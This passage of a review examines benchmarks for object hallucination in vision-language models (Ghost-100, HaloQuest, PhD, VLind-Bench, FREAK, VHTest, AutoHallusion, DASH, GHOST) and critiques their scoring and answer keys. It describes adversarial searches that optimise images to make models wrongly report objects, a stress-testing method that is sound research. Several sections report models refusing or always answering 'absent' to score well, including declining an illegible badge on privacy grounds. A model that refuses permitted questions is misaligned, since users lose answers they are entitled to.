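*COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) is an early compromise between the two methods. It takes a COCO caption, changes one noun, and generates an image for each version with Stable Diffusion. The generator reuses part of the first image's internal layout for the second, so the two images share much of their composition. Both are wholly generated, so the comparison isn't between an untouched original and an edited copy. But the generator can still change other details along with the noun, and it may draw one object worse than the other.

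For edited photographs, a control edit would help separate the effect of the missing object from the effect of editing. A researcher could use the same program to replace the keyboard in one copy of the desk photograph with a toaster and in another copy with a different keyboard, so that both have editing traces in the same place. If the model stops reporting a mouse only in the copy with the toaster, those traces are an unlikely explanation. If it stops in both copies, the edit itself has changed the answer.

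## Scenes with an expected object missing or an unexpected one present

When an editor erases an object from a photograph, the rest of the scene often still suggests it. Researchers can also generate such scenes, for example a singer on stage with a hand raised to the mouth but no microphone. A model that relies on expectation may report the microphone anyway. The opposite test shows something improbable, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, and such a model may report the usual torch.

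The two tests detect different errors. With the singer, the only possible mistake about the microphone is saying that it is there. With the statue, the model can miss the sword, report a torch that is not there, or both, so telling these errors apart requires a question about each object.

### Ghost-100

Jiang and colleagues divided the 800 generated images of Ghost-100 into eight categories of 100. Three categories show blurred, blank or nonsensical text, and three show clocks and displays on which the time should be unreadable. In the other two, an expected object is missing. The setting suggests the object in *scene_schema*, and a person's posture, role or action suggests it in *human_intent*.

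Each image comes with five prompts that put increasing pressure on the model. In the object categories, level 2 tells the model to check the whole image, including the edges, and asks "Is there a mic?" Level 3 adds that small, blurred or partly hidden microphones count. Levels 4 and 5 tell the model to answer "present" when it is unsure. This instruction changes the rule for answering "present" as well as the tone, although Jiang and colleagues describe tone as the only thing that varies. A model that cannot rule out a microphone in a dark corner of the stage would be following the instruction if it answered "present" at level 5, so the answer would be weak evidence of hallucination.

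The prompts for text and clocks have a similar problem. At level 1, the prompt asks whether the name on a badge is clearly visible, while at level 2 it asks the model to transcribe the name, which presupposes that it is readable. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on an earlier version of Ghost-100 that had 600 images and no missing objects. People judged whether each response was a hallucination. Hallucination rates rose sharply from level 1 to level 2 for all three models, but stronger pressure sometimes lowered them again. The rise may come from the false presupposition rather than the tone, as with the questions about erased mustard in ReactBench.

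Jiang and colleagues score responses in two ways. The H-Rate measures how often a model hallucinates:

$$\text{H-Rate} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{hallucinated responses}}{\text{valid responses}}$$

In the object categories, any response that contains "present" or "yes" counts as hallucinated, even if it also contains "absent". The H-Score measures how confident and detailed the claim is. GPT-4o-mini assigns it after reading the prompt and the response, without seeing the image:

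- 1: the model denies that the target is there or declines to answer.
- 2: it describes other things in the image but does not claim to see the target.
- 3: it makes a tentative claim.
- 4: it makes a confident claim with little detail.
- 5: it adds invented details, as in "a fire extinguisher behind the firefighter on the left".

Several of the nine open-weight models had H-Rates near zero on missing objects at every level of pressure, but they often invented names and times. At level 5, most models gave a time for nearly all the unreadable clocks.

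The detailed figures combine all eight categories, and 600 of the 800 images at each level are of text or clocks. DeepSeek-VL-7B's H-Rate rose from 38.6% at level 1 to 63.8% at level 5, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 21.4% to 37.6%. Even if DeepSeek-VL had reported all 200 missing objects as present at level 5, it would still have invented a name or a time for more than half of the other 600 images. The combined figure reveals more about missing objects for Gemma-4-E4B, which hallucinated on 12 images at level 1, 108 at level 3 and only one at level 5. At level 5 it therefore reported at most one of the 200 missing objects as present, despite the instruction to answer "present" when unsure.

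InternVL2.5-8B's results raise some doubt about the scoring. Its H-Rate was about 14% at every level, but its average H-Score never exceeded 1.24. If 14% of its responses had scored at least 3 and the rest 1, the average would have been at least 0.14 × 3 + 0.86 × 1 = 1.28. GPT-4o-mini must therefore have rated some responses as harmless even though they count as hallucinations in the H-Rate. One possible cause is how answers containing both "present" and "absent" were treated, which would affect only the object categories.

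### Whether the objects are really missing

According to Jiang and colleagues, the design guarantees that every target is absent or unreadable. Their own audit contradicts this. It has three stages, of which only the second checks whether the target is missing:

1. GPT-4o-mini rates the visual quality of candidate images on four scales. This stage belongs to the generation process, so the team did not apply it to the finished set.
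2. GPT-4o-mini answers two questions about each image. In the object categories, these are whether the object is absent and whether the scene suggests it strongly enough for the absence to be noticeable. Of the 800 images, 717 passed.
3. GPT-4o-mini sorts those 717 images into eight groups without knowing their categories. It chose the intended group for 96.1% of them, but for only 80.5% of those in *scene_schema*.

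The pass rate in the second stage was 100% for the misleading analogue dials but only 78% for *human_intent*, the lowest of all categories. A *human_intent* image could fail because it contained the object or because the scene did not suggest the object strongly enough, and the published results do not separate the two. The main results include all 800 images, even those that failed. If all 22 failures contained the object, a perfect model would have a false-yes rate of 22% in this category by the key-error formula. The true effect is probably smaller, but it could still exceed a good model's real error rate.

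A faulty image distorts the H-Score even more. If the image does contain a fire extinguisher behind the firefighter, a correct and detailed description of it receives a 5, the worst score, because GPT-4o-mini grades the description without access to the image.

The audit also relies on a multimodal model, which may share the errors of the models being tested. *GHOST* (2025), an unrelated project, had 40 people cast more than 3,000 votes on whether they could see the supposedly absent object. A similar check of the 200 object images in Ghost-100 would take much less work.

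### Rewarding models that refuse

As with AMBER's existence questions, a model that always answered "absent" or declined to answer would get a perfect result on Ghost-100. Gemma-4-E4B may have made only one error at level 5 because it inspects images carefully, or because forceful prompts make it refuse whatever the image shows. In a level 5 response that Hong and colleagues reproduce, for example, a model withheld the name on an illegible badge, citing privacy and security. This counts as a success, although the model would presumably have given the same reason if the badge had been readable. Adding images in which the singer does hold a microphone would distinguish careful models from those that simply refuse.

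Wang, Bingham and colleagues, in *HaloQuest*, included questions that have a definite answer. They collected popular images from online galleries of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion pictures, and added photographs from the Open Images collection. People kept only images that were interesting or unusual but still coherent and free of visible defects. Of the 7,748 questions, 4,546 concern generated images. The team reserved 608 questions for testing, of three types:

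- 304 have a false premise, such as a question about the colour of a flag on a building that has none.
- 121 lack sufficient context, such as "What is the name of this city?"
- 183 are visually challenging but answerable, such as a question about the last letter on a sign.

The table gives the percentage of answers that human raters accepted. The three commercial models answered only the questions about images without people.

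| Model | False premise | Insufficient context | Visually challenging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4 | 91.0 | 57.3 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 80.6 | 58.3 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | 64.7 | 80.6 | 46.9 | 62.9 |
| InstructBLIP 12B | 28.4 | 6.6 | 33.3 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA 13B | 2.3 | 2.5 | 30.6 | 10.9 |

The overall score still favours refusal. The right answer to 425 of the 608 test questions (70%) amounts to "that is not in the picture" or "the picture does not show this", so a model that gave only such answers could score about 70%, slightly more than GPT-4o did on its part of the test. The separate scores would make this clear, because the model would fail nearly all of the visually challenging questions. They also show that Gemini's lead over GPT-4o came entirely from questions that cannot be answered from the image.

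Training on HaloQuest taught BLIP2 8B more than refusal. It raised the model's score from 5.0% to 33.0% on questions with false premises and from 26.8% to 38.3% on visually challenging questions. The HaloQuest-trained model also scored 71.0% on VQA v2, a large set of ordinary questions about photographs, compared with 70.5% for a version trained on VQA v2 alone.

Annotators removed or rewrote questions that strong models answered too easily, so these scores probably overstate error rates in everyday use. Models that did well on HaloQuest's generated images also tended to do well on its photographs.

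### Square wheels and blue apples

HaloQuest's images are unusual, but its questions are often about something other than the unusual part. In *PhD*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked about the unusual part itself. They used ChatGPT to write pairs of descriptions, such as "a car with square wheels" and "a car with round wheels", and the image generators Doubao and DALL-E 3 to draw the improbable one in each pair. When an image came out wrong, they changed the prompt, repainted part of the image or discarded the whole image.

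This produced 750 images with two questions each. The correct answer to "Does the car have square wheels?" is yes, and the correct answer to "Does the car have round wheels?" is no. A wrong answer to the first question means that the model missed an unexpected feature, and a wrong answer to the second means that it reported an expected one. The PhD Index combines the shares of yes questions and no questions that the model answers correctly:

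$$\text{PhD Index} = \frac{2\,R_{\text{yes}}\,R_{\text{no}}}{R_{\text{yes}} + R_{\text{no}}}$$

A model that always answers yes scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.534 on the improbable images, barely better than guessing. Qwen-VL, the best open model in the study, scored from 0.475 on counting to 0.820 on emotions. Models that make different errors can get the same score on the index. One that recognises 90% of the improbable features but rejects only 40% of the normal ones scores 0.55, as does one that gets 55% of each right.

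PhD provides little evidence that improbability itself made the questions hard. LLaVA-1.5 scored only 0.443 on the benchmark's ordinary photographs, lower than on the improbable images. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions for the photographs, so the two scores are not directly comparable. A fair comparison would require asking the same two questions about a car with round wheels.

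Some of the published examples also have doubtful answer keys. For an image of books in a swimming pool, one question is whether there is water in the pool, and the expected answer is no, although a pool can contain both. Another question is whether a camel has one hump. The right answer is yes, but this is not improbable, since one-humped camels are common. For a bicycle with square wheels, the list of examples gives the same question twice, once with the answer yes and once with no, which may be only a printing error.

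### Separating language priors from other failures

A model shown an image of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword may answer that the statue is holding a torch. The model may be relying on a language prior, a tendency to answer from patterns in text and ignore the image. But it may also have failed to recognise the statue, or it may tend not to affirm anything that contradicts common knowledge. A correct answer doesn't necessarily show that the model can overcome a language prior, because it may never have learned that the statue holds a torch.

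In *VLind-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these possibilities with four tests. To pass each test, the model must correctly judge one true statement and one false statement.

1. **Knowledge.** The model sees the normal statue and judges from common sense whether it is holding a torch and whether it is holding a sword.
2. **Perception.** It sees the statue with the sword and judges whether the picture contains the Statue of Liberty and whether it contains an umbrella.
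3. **Commonsense bias.** It sees the same picture along with a sentence stating that the statue is holding a sword. The prompt tells it to follow the sentence and forget common sense when judging the statements about the sword and the torch.
4. **Language prior.** It judges those two statements again from the picture alone, and the prompt again tells it to forget common sense.

The final score covers only the cases in which the model passed the first three tests:

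$$S_{\mathrm{LP}} = \frac{\text{cases in which the model passes all four tests}}{\text{cases in which it passes the first three}}$$

A higher score means less reliance on language priors. GPT-4 wrote 550 improbable situations, and three graduate students kept 421. DALL-E 3 drew each one twelve times, as photorealistic images, illustrations and cartoons. The students voted on every picture and kept 2,274 of the 5,052 (45%), which left 302 situations with at least one usable picture.

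The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the pass rate on the fourth test over all cases, regardless of their results on the first three tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Commonsense bias | Language prior | Fourth test, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 88.1 | 97.7 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
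| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 59.9 | 92.1 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 58.6 | 73.5 | 28.2 | 14.6 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | 0.0 |

The first three tests considerably change the interpretation of the fourth. LLaVA-1.5 7B failed the fourth test every time, but it also failed every knowledge and perception test, as a model would if it gave the same answer to every statement. Its failures on the fourth test therefore may not mean that it ignores images completely. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B did equally badly on the fourth test over all cases, but LLaVA's score was almost three times InstructBLIP's in the cases that counted.

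However, those cases differ between models. GPT-4o passed the knowledge and commonsense tests in 90% of all cases, but InstructBLIP 7B passed them in only 17%, so their final scores cover largely different questions.

A more serious weakness is that the perception test checks only one main object. A model may recognise the Statue of Liberty but not be able to make out what is in its hand. It would then pass the perception test and fail the fourth test, and the failure would look like reliance on a language prior. A better check would be to ask the model to identify the sword in a close-up that leaves out the rest of the statue.

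Results by topic suggest that unclear pictures also contribute to low scores. GPT-4o's final score was only 61% for situations about weight, and OmniLMM's was zero. Lee and colleagues infer that models lack a robust concept of weight, but weight is also hard to draw. For the weight situations that remained in the benchmark, the students had kept only about 3 of every 12 pictures, compared with nearly 11 of 12 for diet.

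Lee and colleagues also conclude that models with larger language components rely less on language priors, but the evidence is mixed. InstructBLIP's final score rose from 14.6% with 7 billion parameters to 57.8% with 13 billion, while LLaVA-NeXT's fell from 61.1% with 34 billion to 58.6% with 72 billion. OmniLMM, with 12 billion parameters, did better than either model. Its developers had trained it on human corrections of hallucinated passages, which may matter more than size.

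### Small changes to ordinary scenes

*FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) created its images in two steps, because generators tend to draw the normal version of an improbable scene. Seedream 3.0 first generated a normal picture, such as a traffic light, and the editing model SeedEdit 3.0 then changed one detail, such as swapping the red and green lights. The team reviewed every image and question by hand, removed near-duplicates and kept only realistic images that showed the intended change. The final set has 1,786 images and 1,799 questions.

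Of these questions, 799 are open-ended and 1,000 are multiple-choice. The four options are the correct answer, the common-sense answer, another wrong answer and "The correct answer is not listed". This lets researchers count a model's common-sense answers separately from its other mistakes. As a baseline, 100 undergraduates who did not know the purpose of the study answered about 18 questions each. The table gives rounded percentages, with other errors calculated as the remainder.

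| | All: correct | All: common-sense | All: other error | Counting: correct | Counting: common-sense | Counting: other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 87 | 7 | 6 | 89 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 45 | 13 | 19 | 46 | 34 |
| MiniCPM-4V | 41 | 41 | 17 | 25 | 41 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39 | 47 | 14 | 17 | 52 | 32 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 33 | 42 | 25 | 19 | 35 | 46 |

The study covered systems from 2025, and even the best model answered only about 45% of the questions correctly. Roughly three quarters of GPT-4.1's errors were the common-sense answer, but more than a third of the answers to counting questions were neither correct nor the common-sense one. Since over 90% of the counting questions involve fewer than six items, these errors suggest poor perception rather than difficulty with large numbers.

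Yin and colleagues found that prompting models to reason step by step consistently lowered their accuracy. As the reasoning went on, models tended to lose confidence in the correct answer and move towards a wrong option. On VLind-Bench, step-by-step reasoning raised LLaVA-NeXT 72B's final score from 58.6% to 72.8% but lowered OmniLMM's from 81.4% to 50.8%.

### Hallucination, prior knowledge or a bad drawing?

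A model that reports a torch when the picture shows a sword has reported an object that is not there, so its answer fits the definition of object hallucination. But the answer may still be a reasonable inference from an unclear picture. Bayes' rule describes how a careful observer should combine the picture with prior knowledge:

$$\frac{P(\text{sword} \mid \text{picture})}{P(\text{torch} \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid \text{sword})}{P(\text{picture} \mid \text{torch})} \times \frac{P(\text{sword})}{P(\text{torch})}$$

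Suppose that, before looking, the observer considers a torch 1,000 times as likely as a sword. If a blurred shape fits a sword 50 times better than a torch, the odds are still 20 to 1 in favour of the torch, and "torch" is the sensible answer. If the picture is clear enough to fit a sword 100,000 times better, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the sword, and answering "torch" shows too much reliance on expectation.

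Prior knowledge also makes models more accurate on ordinary images, where a vague shape in the statue's hand is almost always a torch. A model that never relied on expectation might do well on PhD and FREAK but do worse on most photographs, just as models trained on SpuriVerse's generated images did worse on ordinary questions.

The human baseline is the best reply. The undergraduates presumably had expectations about traffic lights too, yet they answered 87% of FREAK's questions correctly and gave the common-sense answer to only 7%, so most of the pictures must be clear enough to overcome a person's expectations. The excuse is weaker still because Yin and colleagues warned the students that images might be counterintuitive and gave the models matching guidance, and VLind-Bench prompts models to forget common sense. After such a warning, neither a person nor a model should treat a sword as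 a thousand times less likely than a torch.

This reply shows that the models' answers are worse than people's, but not why. A picture that is clear to a person may be blurred to a model that processes it in less detail. In FREAK the edit is small and the rest of the object looks normal, so a model that perceives only the overall shape would give the common-sense answer even if it used all the visual information it had. Results from two benchmarks fit this explanation. GPT-4o passed VLind-Bench's fourth test, which uses improbable subjects such as a medieval knight on a motorcycle, in 89% of cases, while GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 42% of FREAK's questions about details. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and question formats also differ. If enlarging the edited detail corrected most of a model's errors, poor perception would be the more likely cause.

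The third possibility is that the generator drew the object badly. A generator asked for square wheels may produce rounded squares, which some people would call round. PhD, VLind-Bench and FREAK all use people to remove such images, but reviewers who know what a picture is supposed to show may recognise a sword where a stranger would see a stick. FREAK's undergraduates didn't know what the pictures were supposed to show, so their answers are better evidence of whether the pictures are clear. But 100 students answered about 18 questions each, which gives only about one answer per question. That is enough for a reliable average, but not to identify the pictures that most people would misread. With five or more answers to each question, Yin and colleagues could drop the unclear pictures and score the models on the rest.

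A model could also do well on PhD and FREAK without examining the images carefully, by always choosing the improbable answer, which is nearly always correct. Always refusing would work similarly on Ghost-100. VLind-Bench's knowledge test includes normal pictures, but its prompt includes an instruction to answer from common sense, which reveals the kind of answer required. FREAK already generates a normal version of each scene before editing it, so scoring both versions together, as BEAF does, would remove the advantage of always choosing the improbable answer.

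## Searching for images that cause errors

ODE, BEAF and FREAK choose their images by a rule and then count a model's errors. A search instead uses a model's errors or predictions to decide which images to make or keep. Choosing images by a rule can estimate how often a model fails on the kind of image the rule produces, while a search can show that a failure exists and what it looks like.

Suppose a model wrongly reports a mouse in one of every 1,000 generated images of desks without one. A researcher who tests 100 such images will probably see no errors, and can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 3%. Another researcher tests 50,000 images and publishes the 50 or so that fooled the model. The model is wrong on all of the published images only because the researcher left out the ones it got right. The published images are still useful because they prove that the error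 happens, and they may share a feature, such as a coiled cable, that nobody would have thought to test.

The number of failures found in a model also depends on how good the search is. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a program that learns to write questions a multimodal model will get wrong. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best simpler method.

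### VHTest

VHTest, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, lies between the two methods. It steers an image generator towards images likely to cause errors, but also keeps those that models get right.

Its first step finds photographs that may cause errors. Programs such as CLIP and DINOv2 convert each image into a list of numbers, and similar images should get similar lists. Many multimodal models use CLIP to process images, so if CLIP gives two different photographs nearly identical lists, those models may confuse them too. Huang and colleagues searched COCO for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 according to CLIP but at most 0.55 according to DINOv2, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They wrote 800 questions about the 200 pairs that CLIP rated most alike, with 100 questions for each of eight types of error. GPT-4V answered 204 of the 800 questions incorrectly.

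GPT-4V then received examples of its own errors and described what might have caused them and how to produce more such images. For each type of error, it condensed ten descriptions into one. The description for counting mentions objects that are closely packed, overlapping or partly visible. GPT-4V had made no errors about shape, so for that type it explained wrong answers that the team had made up.

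Finally, DALL-E 3 generated images from the eight descriptions, and people wrote 150 questions and answers for each type. The table gives GPT-4V's accuracy in percent.

| Type of question | COCO photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 88.0 | 42.7 |
| Shape | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Colour | 92.0 | 46.0 |
| Orientation | 28.0 | 15.3 |
| Reading text | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| Size | 98.0 | 41.3 |
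| Position | 70.0 | 54.7 |
| Counting | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| Average | 74.5 | 38.3 |

The 36-point gap combines the effects of two differences, because the second set of images is both generated and deliberately difficult. The DALL-E 3 prompt required images that "MUST cause multi-modal LLMs to provide incorrect responses". For existence questions, annotators also used GPT-4V to suggest absent objects that would be expected in the scene or that resembled something in it. The COCO photographs are not a neutral baseline either, because Huang and colleagues chose them for confusing CLIP.

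Separating the two differences would require images that DALL-E 3 drew from ordinary descriptions, and a small counting experiment comes close to this. Huang and colleagues generated ten images from a description based on three questions that GPT-4V had got wrong, and ten from a description based on three it had got right. GPT-4V answered 30% of the first group correctly and 70% of the second. The other two models also did worse on the first group. Both groups came from the same generator, so deliberate difficulty probably explains much of the gap. GPT-4V's 70% is also slightly higher than its 60% on the COCO counting questions, so there is no sign here that generated images are harder in themselves. But ten images per group are too few to be conclusive, and another small test suggested that the choice of generator also affects the scores.

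Question format also matters. When Huang and colleagues turned the same 1,200 items into yes/no questions, GPT-4V scored 61.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Contradicting a model's expectations

VHTest starts from a model's errors, whereas *AutoHallusion* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model's predictions about a scene before it is shown the image. It asks the model which objects are likely to be in a scene described in words, then builds an image that contradicts the answer. It may insert an out-of-place object, such as a cooking pot in an office. It may add one of two objects that usually go together, such as a coffee maker, and ask about the other, the coffee beans. Or it may erase an object that the rest of the scene suggests. The scenes come from DALL-E 3 or COCO.

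Wu and colleagues report that they induced hallucinations in 97.7% of cases with generated scenes and 98.7% with photographs. These are not error rates per question. The program asks several questions about each image, some of them with extra information, and succeeds if any answer is wrong or contradicts another. If a model is wrong with probability *p* on each of *k* independent questions, then

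$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

GPT-4V answered 66.0% of questions correctly on the fixed benchmark that the team later compiled from these cases, so *p* would be 0.34. With ten independent questions per image, the chance of at least one error on an image would be 1 − 0.66<sup>10</sup>, or 98%. The number of questions varies and the errors are not independent, but the example shows how a model that answers about two-thirds of questions correctly can make at least one error on nearly every image.

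Wu and colleagues made a more informative comparison by inserting different objects into scenes shown to GPT-4V. In 200 scenes the object was chosen to be out of place, in 200 it was random, and in 200 it suited the scene.

| Inserted object | Any error or contradiction | Wrong about the object's presence |
|---|---|---|
| Out of place | 96.0% | 62.0% |
| Random | 98.5% | 50.5% |
| Suited to the scene | 93.0% | 27.5% |

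The overall success rate is nearly the same whether or not the object contradicts expectations, so it reveals little about how much expectations influence the model. The last column suggests that GPT-4V overlooked objects more often when they did not belong, but the objects differ between the groups, and some are easier to recognize than others. Poor perception also contributes to the errors. When the team enlarged the out-of-place objects from 100 to 400 pixels across, in scenes 1,024 pixels wide, the share of errors about their presence fell from 78.5% to 43.5%.

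The pasted objects look artificial, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so the results do not show whether the same errors would occur on ordinary photographs.

### DASH: using generated images to find real ones

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) addresses this problem by using generated images only as search queries. It looks for images that lead a model to wrongly answer yes to "Can you see a leopard in this image?", and repeats the search for 379 other objects.

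For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest it without containing it. One version of DASH uses these descriptions directly to search for images. The other, DASH-OPT, turns each description into a generated image and adjusts the generator's inputs *C* to minimize

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes} \mid g(C)) \;-\; \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object} \mid g(C))\bigr)$$

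where *g(C)* is the resulting image. The first term falls as the tested model becomes more confident that the object is there. The second rises if an object detector finds it, which discourages the program from simply drawing the object. For the gar, a kind of fish, 25 steps of adjustment raised the probability that the model PaliGemma would say yes from 0.03 to as much as 0.68, while the detector's confidence stayed at 0.00. The sum fell from 3.5 to 0.4.

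The generated image then serves as a query in ReLAION-5B, a collection of some five billion images from the web:

1. DASH retrieves the 20 images most similar to each query, 1,000 per object.
2. It keeps those for which the model says yes and the detector's confidence is at most 0.1.
3. For each of these it retrieves 50 similar images, leaving out near-duplicates, and applies the same two conditions.
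4. It groups the remaining images into clusters.

The third step distinguishes a systematic error from an isolated one. Wrongly detecting a leopard in one picture of beads could be an accident, but PaliGemma made this error on a whole cluster of such pictures.

Across three models, DASH found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images in total. The optimized images were better queries than the descriptions. With PaliGemma, they led to 221,700 images in 3,895 clusters, compared with 99,300 images in 1,892 clusters for the descriptions. They also led to errors further from the original descriptions, such as the one with the beads, where the search started from a description of cracks in a rock.

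DASH retrieves the images it reports from the web, and the model fails on these too, so the look of generated images can't be the only cause of the model's errors. But the retrieved images are not a random sample of the web, let alone of the pictures people show to a model, and they include cartoons and video-game scenes as well as photographs. DASH also drops generated images that don't lead to errors on web images, so its totals don't show how often an error on a generated image carries over to web images.

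### When the search finds correct answers

A search for false yeses also collects images in which the object is really there. Using the earlier symbols, with *e* for the key error rate, *s* for the yes rate when the object is present and *h* for the true false-yes rate, the share of apparent errors that are correct answers is

$$\frac{e\,s}{e\,s + (1-e)\,h}$$

If only 1% of the images contain the object, and the model answers yes for 95% of those and 1% of the others, then 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or 49%, of the yes answers counted as hallucinations would be correct.

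Photographs have the same problem. PaliGemma answered yes to 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about objects labeled absent. When Augustin and colleagues inspected these 137 cases, they found that the object was present in 25.5% and that 22.6% were ambiguous. A quarter of the apparent errors therefore came from 35 wrong labels, 0.8% of the 4,500.

DASH reduces this problem with its strict detector filter. In a sample of 3,800 images, ten per object, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. The mistakes were concentrated in a few objects. For example, the detector did not count trucks and vans as cars, and it missed plush mice.

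Augustin and colleagues also built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from images that had caused errors in both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people confirmed that each of its 1,341 negative images lacked the object. PaliGemma 2 correctly answered no for 97.3% of the absent objects in POPE but only 40.9% in DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini, the best model they tested on DASH-B, scored 76.7%. Neither benchmark measures the error rate in everyday use. POPE's questions come from a fixed rule, and its results suggest that false yeses are uncommon on its photographs, while DASH-B shows that many occur on other images.

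Many of the errors are specific to a model. Only 18% to 19% of the images that DASH found using other models also caused errors in the two versions of Qwen2-VL, and 11% caused errors in Llama 3.2-VL.

### GHOST: redrawing a photograph until the model says yes

*GHOST* describes a search that starts from a photograph and redraws it. The new image should stay close to the original, should not contain the object, and should make the model confident that it does. The program adjusts *c*, the list of numbers by which CLIP represents the image, to minimize

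$$-\log p(\text{yes} \mid c) \;+\; \lambda_1 \cos(c, t) \;+\; \lambda_2 \lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2$$

Here *c<sub>0</sub>* represents the original photograph and *t* represents texts such as "a photo of a knife". The first term rewards confidence in the wrong answer, the second penalizes similarity to the object's name, and the third penalizes distance from the original. The weights *λ<sub>1</sub>* and *λ<sub>2</sub>* balance the three terms.

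A small network translates *c* into the tested model's internal format, so the program does not have to generate an image at every step. Once the model's confidence passes a threshold, Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph from a partly noisy copy, guided by *c*. A detector discards images that seem to contain the object. The search succeeds if the model then outputs "yes" for one of the remaining images.

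The developers used ten kinds of COCO object. For each, they took the photographs that lacked the object according to COCO's labels and kept the 1,000 that CLIP rated most similar to the object's name. They then excluded photographs for which the model already answered yes. The search succeeded for 28.1% to 32.4% of the rest, depending on the model.

These rates measure how often the search succeeded at particular settings, and are not false-yes rates. When the developers started from random photographs for four objects, but allowed larger changes and required less confidence, the search succeeded 39% of the time. The settings also differed between models. GLM-4.1V-Thinking had the highest rate, 32.4%, but the developers used a lower confidence threshold and much weaker penalties for it, so this rate does not show that it is easier to fool than LLaVA-v1.6, which had a rate of 28.1%.

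When people were asked whether the redrawn images contained the object, they answered no in 89% of responses for images made for LLaVA-v1.6 and 86.3% for those made for Qwen2.5-VL. On control images that did contain the object, they answered yes 91.2% of the time, so they were paying attention but sometimes made mistakes. The detector filter was less strict than DASH's, with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.1. In a test on five objects with Qwen2.5-VL, the developers discarded every image in which any of four detectors found the object, and the search still succeeded for 22.7% of photographs.

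Images made for one model often caused errors in others. GPT-4o answered yes, the object was present, for 66.5% of the images made for Qwen2.5-VL, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 58.6%. Errors in the answer key cannot explain most of these answers. If 13.7% of the images really contained the object and GPT-4o answered yes for 95% of those, its corrected false-yes rate would be (0.665 − 0.130) / 0.863, or 62%.

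The steering may not account for all of the 66.5%, though. The developers had removed photographs that already caused errors in Qwen2.5-VL, but GPT-4o might have answered yes to some of the remaining originals, or to versions that Stable Diffusion redrew without steering. Testing GPT-4o on both would give a baseline.

Both teams also used their images for training, with modest results. PaliGemma's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B and from 93.2% to 95.4% on AMBER's existence questions, but fell slightly on POPE. Training on GHOST's images raised Qwen2.5-VL's POPE score from 88.7 to 93.2. That gain is probably inflated, because the GHOST team trained several versions and chose the one that did best on POPE.

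### Why GHOST's 30% and DASH's 0.1% are not comparable

The GHOST paper also reports running DASH on COCO, with a success rate of 0.1%. The table shows the underlying counts, with the DASH percentages recalculated to two decimal places.

| Search | Tested model | Images in the pool | False yeses found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Qwen2.5-VL | 9,423 | 2,816 | 29.9% |
| GHOST | LLaVA-v1.6 | 8,786 | 2,468 | 28.1% |
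| GHOST | GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 8,889 | 2,880 | 32.4% |
| DASH, descriptions | Qwen2.5-VL | 118,000 | 57 | 0.05% |
| DASH, descriptions | LLaVA-v1.6 | 118,000 | 153 | 0.13% |
| DASH, optimized images | Qwen2.5-VL | 118,000 | 42 | 0.04% |

GHOST's denominator is the number of photographs it tried to alter, while DASH's is the size of the whole collection it could search. In its original form, DASH retrieves only 1,000 images per object in the first round, so it probably never tested the model on most of the 118,000 images.

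The numerators also differ, because DASH has to find photographs that already fool the model, whereas GHOST creates images that do. GHOST excludes the kind of photograph DASH looks for. It dropped 577 of its 10,000 starting photographs because Qwen2.5-VL already answered yes to them. That 5.8% is closer to an ordinary false-yes rate than either figure in the table, although the photographs were unusually suggestive and some may have contained an unlabelled object.

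COCO is also poorly suited to DASH, which relies on a collection of billions of images to find rare errors. The GHOST paper acknowledges this and offers the comparison only as a point of reference. The comparison shows that altering photographs from a small collection produces far more failures than searching that collection, but not that DASH is three hundred times worse at finding errors in a very large one.

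### The banana and the knife

In one of GHOST's examples, a photograph shows a banana on a plate, and several models correctly answer that there is no knife. In the redrawn version, the banana's stem looks somewhat like the edge of a knife, and the models answer that there is one.

This is an object hallucination by the usual definition, because the picture contains no knife. But an association between plates and knives may have contributed little to the error. The models may have misread a shape that resembles a blade, as a person might at a glance. Some people apparently made this kind of mistake, since 13.7% of human responses to the images for Qwen2.5-VL were "yes".

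GHOST's objective probably favours such resemblances. The program must raise the model's confidence that the object is present without drawing the object or moving far from the original image. It can do this by reshaping things already in the image to look like the object. In one published sequence, vase-like forms appear as the model becomes more confident that there is a vase. Other changes make the answer key debatable. One redrawn kitchen looks like a cabin, and Qwen2.5-VL describes it as the inside of a boat. If the image does show the inside of a boat, it is unclear whether it should count as containing one.

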